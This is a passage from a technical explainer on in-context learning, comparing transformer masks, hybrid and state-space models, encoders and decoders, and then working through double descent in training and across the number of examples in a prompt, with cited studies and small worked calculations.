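Olmo Hybrid also matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a benchmark for long prompts, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens against Olmo 3's 70.9, but the two models also handled positions differently. When both used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so architecture accounts for about six of the 14 points.

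Models can behave similarly but use different mechanisms. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* looked for function-vector heads in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. In two hybrids, adding the outputs of these heads to a prompt without examples helped mainly when the heads were in attention layers. This steering had little effect on Mamba2, even though Mamba2 could learn flipped labels from examples, so it may represent tasks differently. The models came from different developers and had different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture as well as the matched comparisons do.

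A model with a compressed memory can still use decisive examples. When Lin and colleagues listed the candidate functions in the prompt, Mamba and the transformer both succeeded. Mamba was slightly more accurate with unfamiliar functions, while the transformer generally did better with lists of a new length. Fixed memory alone therefore can't explain why the LSTM and GRU failed on the same task.

### Examples that resemble one another

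Regression experiments usually draw every input independently, whereas neighbouring items in real sequences tend to be related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied inputs whose correlation fades with distance. When the query was unrelated to the examples, ℓ correlated examples were worth only

ℓ_eff = ℓ(1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise in the labels, and k₂ measures correlation, with a value of 1 for independent inputs and more for correlated ones.

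If every input appeared twice, k₂ would be 2. With ρ = 0.01, as in the experiments, 128 examples would be worth about 64. With ρ = 1, they would be worth about 85, because a second noisy label for the same input still adds information. Letey and colleagues derived the formula for linear attention, which is additive memory without decay, but the formula also approximately predicted the error of trained softmax models.

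Errors fell when the query was correlated with the examples before it, modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention. The researchers suggest that softmax attention can focus on the examples most informative for a particular query, while linear attention must use the same summary of the examples for every query. They call this difference an architectural mismatch.

The gradient-descent derivation for linear attention has limited relevance to language models because it omits the softmax, which matters most when a prompt has the sequential structure of real data. The experiments behind this finding used small models and only one pattern of correlation, and the theory doesn't hold if correlations last about as long as the prompt.

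### The left-to-right mask

The attention mask can change the update even when the layers stay the same. The usual left-to-right mask lets each example in a prompt attend only to itself and earlier examples, while a prefix mask lets all the examples attend to one another. The text after the examples is still masked from left to right.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analysed both masks using the linear-attention construction. As the number of layers grows, the prefix model approaches the least-squares answer. The left-to-right model instead approaches the result of one online pass through the examples:

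wⱼ₊₁ = wⱼ + (yⱼ₊₁ − wⱼxⱼ₊₁)xⱼ₊₁ᵀ / |xⱼ₊₁|².

This is a delta rule with a full step, so it fits each new example exactly, at the expense of earlier ones. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 2), least squares gives w = 1.2 in either order, while the left-to-right model approaches w = 1 in this order and w = 2 in the reverse order. For the key with two values, the left-to-right model would approach −1 and the prefix model would approach 0. In this construction, depth and a mask together allow a model made of additive layers to revise its fit to earlier examples.

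A trained network could learn a better method than the construction, so Ding and colleagues trained 24-layer softmax transformers on regression prompts with 40 examples. The mean squared error was 0.0025 with the prefix mask and 0.016 with the left-to-right mask.

They also trained T5 language models from scratch with each mask. The largest prefix model scored 39.5% on MMLU with five examples per prompt, compared with 30.5% for its left-to-right counterpart. The smallest models scored 28.8% and 28.0%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, T5 learns by filling in missing stretches of text, so the gap might not appear in models that learn by predicting the next token.

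Other evidence suggests that the mask matters less. *CodeGen2* (2023) reports that a prefix model only matched a left-to-right one on HumanEval, which tests code writing and is not a direct test of learning from examples. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) finds that idealised versions of left-to-right and fill-in-the-blank training improve at the same main statistical rates as tasks and examples increase. These results don't necessarily conflict with Ding and colleagues' theory, because it concerns one construction and because two methods can improve at the same rate while one has a consistently lower error.

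### Encoders and chains of rules

An encoder such as BERT has no left-to-right mask, so every token can attend to the whole input. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) argues that this helps a model combine many premises. The paper's problems give facts, such as that Batman is kind and generous, and rules, such as that anyone kind and generous is helpful, and the model must decide whether a conclusion follows. The problems test deduction, which causal reasoning requires, but not whether a model can tell an intervention from an association.

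Models were finetuned on 40,000 problems that needed up to seven steps, then tested on problems that needed up to 11. A second test replaced the descriptive words with strings of random characters.

| Finetuned model | Design | Accuracy with ordinary words | Accuracy with random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 71% | 61% |
| BART | Encoder and decoder | 74% | 55% |
| Flan-T5 | Encoder and decoder | 76% | 54% |
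| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder (left to right) | 73% | 53% |

BERT did best with random characters, where its accuracy fell to chance at seven steps and Qwen's at three. With ordinary words, Qwen was slightly more accurate, but Roy and colleagues favour encoders there because of AUC, which measures how reliably a model's scores rank true conclusions above false ones. BERT's AUC was 0.76 with ordinary words, while Qwen's was 0.50, which is chance. With random characters, both models had an AUC of 0.60. Qwen's 73% accuracy with ordinary words is hard to reconcile with a chance-level AUC, unless one answer was much more common or the scores didn't reflect the model's answers.

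The models in this comparison also differ in size, original training data and objective, not only in their masks. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) controls for more of these differences by comparing pairs of encoders and decoders that share their data, architecture and training recipe. In that study, an encoder with 400 million weights beat a decoder with a billion on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder had extra training on the encoder's objective. Decoders were better at generating text. The matched pairs in this study and in *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) still differ in both mask and objective, because next-token prediction needs a causal mask.

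The experiment by Roy and colleagues is also mostly about finetuning. Without finetuning, adding five examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. GPT-5, a reasoning model, solved every problem in both tests, so reading from left to right doesn't prevent a model from solving these problems once it can write out its steps.

### Forcing the examples through a bottleneck

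A model that compresses its prompt can't go back and copy from individual examples, so compression might push it to infer the rule behind them. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested this by splitting a transformer into two networks. The first condensed the examples into a short vector, and the second received only that vector and the query. The baseline was a standard transformer of the same size, in which the query could attend to every example.

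The tasks included regression, classification, pattern puzzles like those in IQ tests, and predicting gene activity after certain genes were removed. The researchers tested generalisation with queries that had three times the spread of those in training, or that combined familiar parts in new ways.

The bottleneck brought no significant benefit. On regression, both designs did much worse on the more widely spread queries, though the standard transformer did slightly better. Yet on most tasks, a linear probe could read the true rule from the bottleneck's short vector, and extra training to make the vector encode the rule more accurately barely helped. Replacing the second network with the correct formula sharply reduced errors on unfamiliar queries on most tasks, so the second network had not learned to apply the rule everywhere, even though the first had found it.

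Suppose the vector correctly encodes a slope of 2, and training queries lie between −1 and 1. The second network has to learn to multiply the slope by the query, but training only tests it in that range. A function that follows 2x up to 1 and then flattens out has the same training loss as true multiplication, and the bottleneck does not make the network more likely to learn multiplication. The network may therefore return 2.5 for a query of 3, when the correct answer is 6.

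The bottleneck did make the models easier to interpret. When the researchers altered the short vector to encode a different rule, the predictions changed accordingly. The same method failed on standard transformers.

One exception to the pattern was tasks whose hidden rule was itself a small neural network, where even the correct formula didn't help. Mittal and colleagues suspect that the small network's weights were too hard to infer from the examples. If so, comparing the query with the examples directly may work better than trying to recover the rule.

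## Double descent across training and inside the prompt

A learner that fits its examples exactly can get worse as it sees more of them. When the labels are noisy, its error may fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Researchers usually study it in training by varying the network's size, training time or amount of data. But when a transformer fits an implicit predictor to its prompt, the result also depends on how closely it fits noisy labels, so its error could also peak as the number of examples in the prompt grows.

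Whether double descent appears inside the prompt depends on the algorithm the model uses, so noisy prompts are a useful test of which algorithm a small transformer trained on regression has learned. Double descent rarely appears in the training of large language models.

### A second descent

Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still make good predictions. This contradicts the textbook view that test error, the error on new data, follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains adjustable numbers. On that view, a model with too few misses real patterns and one with too many also fits accidental ones, so the best size lies in between.

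Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, joined the two patterns into one curve. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with simple models that combine random features of each image. As the number of features grew, test error followed the U and then peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless for classifying digits. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where a learner has just enough capacity to fit its data exactly. With many more features, test error fell below the bottom of the U.

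A network with one hidden layer reached its threshold at about 40,000 weights, because it had ten outputs to fit for each of 4,000 images. Random forests, which average many decision trees, produced a curve of the same shape, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to the wider choice of exact fits that extra capacity allows. Hardly any setting of the weights fits the data exactly near the threshold, but many do far beyond it. The usual methods tend to find one with small weights, which gives a smoother function. When they drew curves through ten points, the weight vector's length was about 695 with 40 features and only about 159 with 4,000.

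Researchers had seen the peak long before 2018. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related results from 1989 and 1990. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces the effect in a linear model. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked the peak because they almost always used regularisation, which discourages an exact fit and hides the peak.

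### Three axes in training and one in the prompt

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep Double Descent* that changing the number of weights is only one way to cross the threshold. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. Larger networks and longer training both raise this number. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that test error behaves unusually when the effective complexity is close to the number of training examples.

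The main experiments used image classifiers, often with some deliberately wrong training labels. Test error peaked at the threshold as the networks got wider. It also rose and then fell while a single large network trained, so longer training eventually reversed the overfitting. In a medium-sized network that could barely fit its data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose without falling again, so stopping early worked best.

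More training examples generally lower the error, but they also move the threshold towards larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small transformers to translate, using 4,000 or 18,000 sentence pairs. Transformers of some sizes did worse with 18,000 pairs because the extra data had moved the threshold close to their size.

Adding wrong labels made the peaks larger, though the translation models and some image classifiers had peaks without this noise. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the peaks come from a mismatch between the model and the data, and that noise makes the mismatch worse.

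The network's weights don't change as it processes a prompt, so the threshold depends on the implicit predictor. If that predictor is a linear rule with 20 unknown weights, the threshold is at 20 examples, whether the transformer has a million weights or a billion.

| What varies | What stays the same | Where a peak can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | Training data and training time | Where the network is just large enough to fit the data |
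| Training time | Network and training data | Where training has just fitted the data |
| Number of training examples | Network and training time | Where the data reach the most the network can fit |
| Number of examples in the prompt | The trained network | Where the examples match the number of unknowns in the implicit predictor |

A peak on the last axis would therefore not show that the network had overfitted during training.

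### Why an exact fit fails near the threshold

For instance, suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, so both weights are 1. The first example has input (1, 0) and the correct label, 1. Many rules fit it, and minimum-norm least squares picks the one with the smallest weights, (1, 0). The squared error in the weights is 1, because the second weight is 0 instead of 1.

The second example is (1, 0.1). Its label should be 1.1, but noise raises it to 1.3. Only one rule fits both examples, and its second weight is 0.3/0.1 = 3, so the squared error rises to 4. The second input varies so little that an exact fit turns a small error in the label into a large error in the weight.

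In *Double Descent Demystified*, a post for the ICLR blog track, Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues identify three conditions for double descent in linear regression: the training inputs vary very little in some direction, the test inputs vary more in that direction, and even the best possible rule doesn't fit the training labels exactly. Removing any one of them removes the effect. For the query (1, 0), for instance, the bad second weight doesn't affect the prediction, because it is multiplied by zero.

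Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the average error exactly. Suppose there are d inputs, each an independent draw from a standard bell curve. Let w be the true weights, σ² the variance of the noise in the labels, and n the number of examples. The excess error is the error on new data beyond the unavoidable σ². When n is below d − 1, it has two parts:

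- **Missing directions.** The examples cover only n of the d dimensions, and the minimum-norm rule ignores the rest. Since the examples point in random directions, they capture n/d of |w|² on average and miss (1 − n/d)|w|².
- **Fitted noise.** The damage from each label's noise depends on how much of its input the other examples leave uncovered, which was 0.1 for the second example above. The squared length of this uncovered part follows a chi-squared distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and its reciprocal averages 1/(d − n − 1). The n examples together add σ²n/(d − n − 1).

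The excess error is therefore

(1 − n/d)|w|² + σ²n/(d − n − 1).

When n is above d + 1, the examples cover every direction and only the noise matters. The same argument with the roles of inputs and examples exchanged gives

σ²d/(n − d − 1).

From n = d − 1 to n = d + 1, the average is infinite. Averages measured in experiments would still be finite, but they would be erratic because a few unlucky prompts dominate them.

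With d = 20, |w|² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the excess error is 0.78 with 10 examples, 4.6 with 18, 5.0 with 22 and 0.26 with 40. Before the peak, the error is lowest with 9 examples, and it doesn't fall below that level again until there are 28. Between 15 and 25 examples, always predicting zero would give a lower error, of 1.

Even a little noise can produce a peak. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses 1,000 input dimensions and a noise variance of 0.01. With |w|² = 1, the formula gives an excess error of 0.19 with 900 examples and 1.11 with 990. Nakkiran explains that a new example near the threshold mostly repeats directions that earlier examples cover, and adds a new direction so weakly that the fit along it is mostly noise.

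### Ridge regression and early stopping

Ridge regression avoids the problem by penalising large weights. With a penalty of 0.1, the two examples above give weights of about (1.09, 0.19) instead of (1, 3). The squared error is 0.66, compared with 1.01 for ridge regression on the first example alone, so the noisy second example now helps.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. With a step size of 0.5, the squared error is 0.78 after 10 steps, 0.10 after 100 and 3.1 after 1,000, and it approaches 4 with further steps. Gradient descent passes close to the true weights, then slowly fits the noise. Newton's method would fit the noise in far fewer iterations, because ten of them are equivalent to 1,024 gradient steps from the same start. A transformer that uses a second-order method, as Fu and colleagues propose, could therefore come much closer to the peak than one that takes the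 same number of gradient steps.

The best ridge penalty is σ²d/|w|², which is 5 in the problem with 20 inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu note that Hastie and colleagues proved that the best penalty removes the double descent shape. The error after a single gradient step from zero has no peak either. With the best step size for each number of examples n, the excess error in this problem is 26/(n + 26). The figures for ridge regression below are approximate.

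| Examples | Minimum-norm least squares | Ridge regression, best penalty | One gradient step, best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 18 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.39 |

The single step beats least squares near the threshold because it is too crude to fit the noise, but by 40 examples that crudeness is a disadvantage.

### What a peak in the prompt would reveal

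These differences make noisy prompts a better test of a model's algorithm than clean ones. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained transformers on linear rules with 20 inputs and compared them with minimum-norm least squares, nearest neighbours, and a rule that averages the products yᵢxᵢ, equivalent to one gradient step. Their main prompts had no noise, so only the missing directions contribute to the least-squares error, which falls in a straight line to zero at 20 examples. Ridge regression with a tiny penalty would have almost the same curve, but moderate noise would make the two curves differ sharply.

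A model's training should determine how it handles that noise. The transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained on noisy prompts behaved like ridge regression with the best penalty, so their error should not peak. The comparison averaged over prompts with fewer examples than input dimensions, so it does not cover prompts past the threshold.

If models trained only on clean prompts kept their algorithms when the labels became noisy, the deep ones, which resemble least squares, would have a peak in error, and the one-layer ones, which are closer to a single gradient step, would not. The deep models, which do better on clean prompts, would then do much worse near the threshold, with an error of about 5.0 against 0.54 at 22 examples in the table.

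A peak in error would be compatible with the Bayesian account. A Bayesian learner that assumes the correct noise level never gets worse on average as examples accumulate. But one trained only on clean prompts would assume that labels are exact, so its ridge penalty would shrink to zero, leaving minimum-norm least squares. On noisy prompts, it would fit the noise and produce a peak, even though its inference was correct given its assumptions. The peak would therefore be evidence that the model treats noisy labels as exact, but could not show whether it weighs hypotheses.

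Finite training data may also make a model rely less on the examples in its prompt. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* finds that, in linear attention, random fluctuations in a limited training set act as regularisation. If that carried over to noisy prompts, it could unintentionally lower a double-descent peak.

A dip in an in-context learning curve can have causes other than double descent. GPT-3's dip on LAMBADA, for example, may have come only from the unfamiliar format. To identify double descent, an experimenter would have to change the number of unknowns and check that the peak moves with it, then add noise and check that the peak grows. This is easy with linear rules but much harder with film reviews, because it isn't clear how many unknowns an implicit predictor of sentiment would have.

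### A peak at the square of the input dimension

Double descent can also occur when a model is trained to learn in context. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified linear attention layer that learns linear rules with d inputs from its prompt. The layer has about d² weights, and each training sequence provides one label for it to predict. Training the layer is therefore a regression problem with about d² unknowns, so its interpolation threshold is at about d² training sequences.

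The errors on new rules and on rules from training both peaked there. When the training rules are varied enough and the prompts long enough, the theory reduces to the large-d least-squares calculation above, with d² in place of d. A problem with 20 inputs can therefore have one threshold at about 400 training sequences and another at 20 examples in the prompt. A ridge penalty on the layer's weights during training lowers the first peak.

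Lu and colleagues then trained fuller models, including softmax transformers with MLPs, with 20, 40 and 80 inputs. All the architectures had a peak. According to the theory, doubling the number of inputs should quadruple the number of training sequences needed to reach the peak. The measured factors were between about 3.2 and 4.4, depending on the architecture. This is good evidence that at least part of the theory holds more generally, since these networks are very different from the layer used in the calculation.

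The error could also rise with longer prompts. Training and test prompts had the same length, so each point on the curve came from a separately trained model, unlike in an ordinary in-context learning curve. Lu and colleagues attribute the most extreme case, in which the error grows without limit, to training without a penalty on the weights.

In their experiments, the models typically made 10,000 passes over a fixed set of sequences, until their fit stopped improving. Language models, by contrast, usually train on text that is almost all new to them, and Lu and colleagues think the peak is unlikely to appear when all the training data is new.

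### Grokking and sudden jumps

Double descent over training time is easy to confuse with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. Double descent instead requires test error to fall, rise and fall again. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that grokking mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets. Grokking also looks more dramatic when measured by accuracy, which can jump while the loss changes less sharply.

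A network can also improve suddenly without first overfitting. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on prompts that switched between several number sequences, each with its own hidden rule. A label marked which sequence was about to resume. To predict the first item after the label, the model had to recall which sequence the label stood for. To predict the second, it could identify the sequence from the first item.

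The models learned to predict the second item much earlier in training than the first, and the two predictions relied on separate circuits. Daniels and colleagues found a similar gap in saved versions of OLMo, an open language model, on a translation task. The late improvement came from a new mechanism and did not require a peak in error beforehand. The fading of in-context learning that Singh and colleagues observed is a different case, because the network lost an ability.

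### Does it matter for language models?

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent has little direct relevance to practice. Studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it. The two researchers suggest that regularisation, including the kind that comes from the training method itself, may explain its absence. They also say that the number of weights may be a poor measure of a neural network's complexity, so a curve plotted against that number can make double descent look stranger than it is.

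The amount of data also helps to explain the absence. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet, which has around a million images in a thousand categories. By that estimate, many large networks were still below the threshold. A language model trained on most of its text only once has even less opportunity to fit it exactly.

Double descent can still occur in models trained on text. The translation transformers had a peak, but they were trained to completion on at most 200,000 sentences, without dropout, a common form of regularisation. Repeating a small dataset many times could recreate those conditions, and they seem more likely to arise in long finetuning on a few thousand examples than in ordinary pretraining. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the research to networks that generate data by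 gradually removing noise, but diffusion models of language would need separate tests.

Jeffares and van der Schaar still think the phenomenon was worth studying, because it made researchers reconsider memorisation, overfitting and the trade-off behind the U-shaped curve. One result is a better idea of what makes a model simple. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, larger models in the second descent can fit the data about as well as smaller ones while being more compressible, so a shorter description is enough to reproduce them. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) continues this line of research. If compressibility is the better measure of simplicity, a network with more weights can be the simpler model, and its success is consistent with the old advice to prefer simple explanations.
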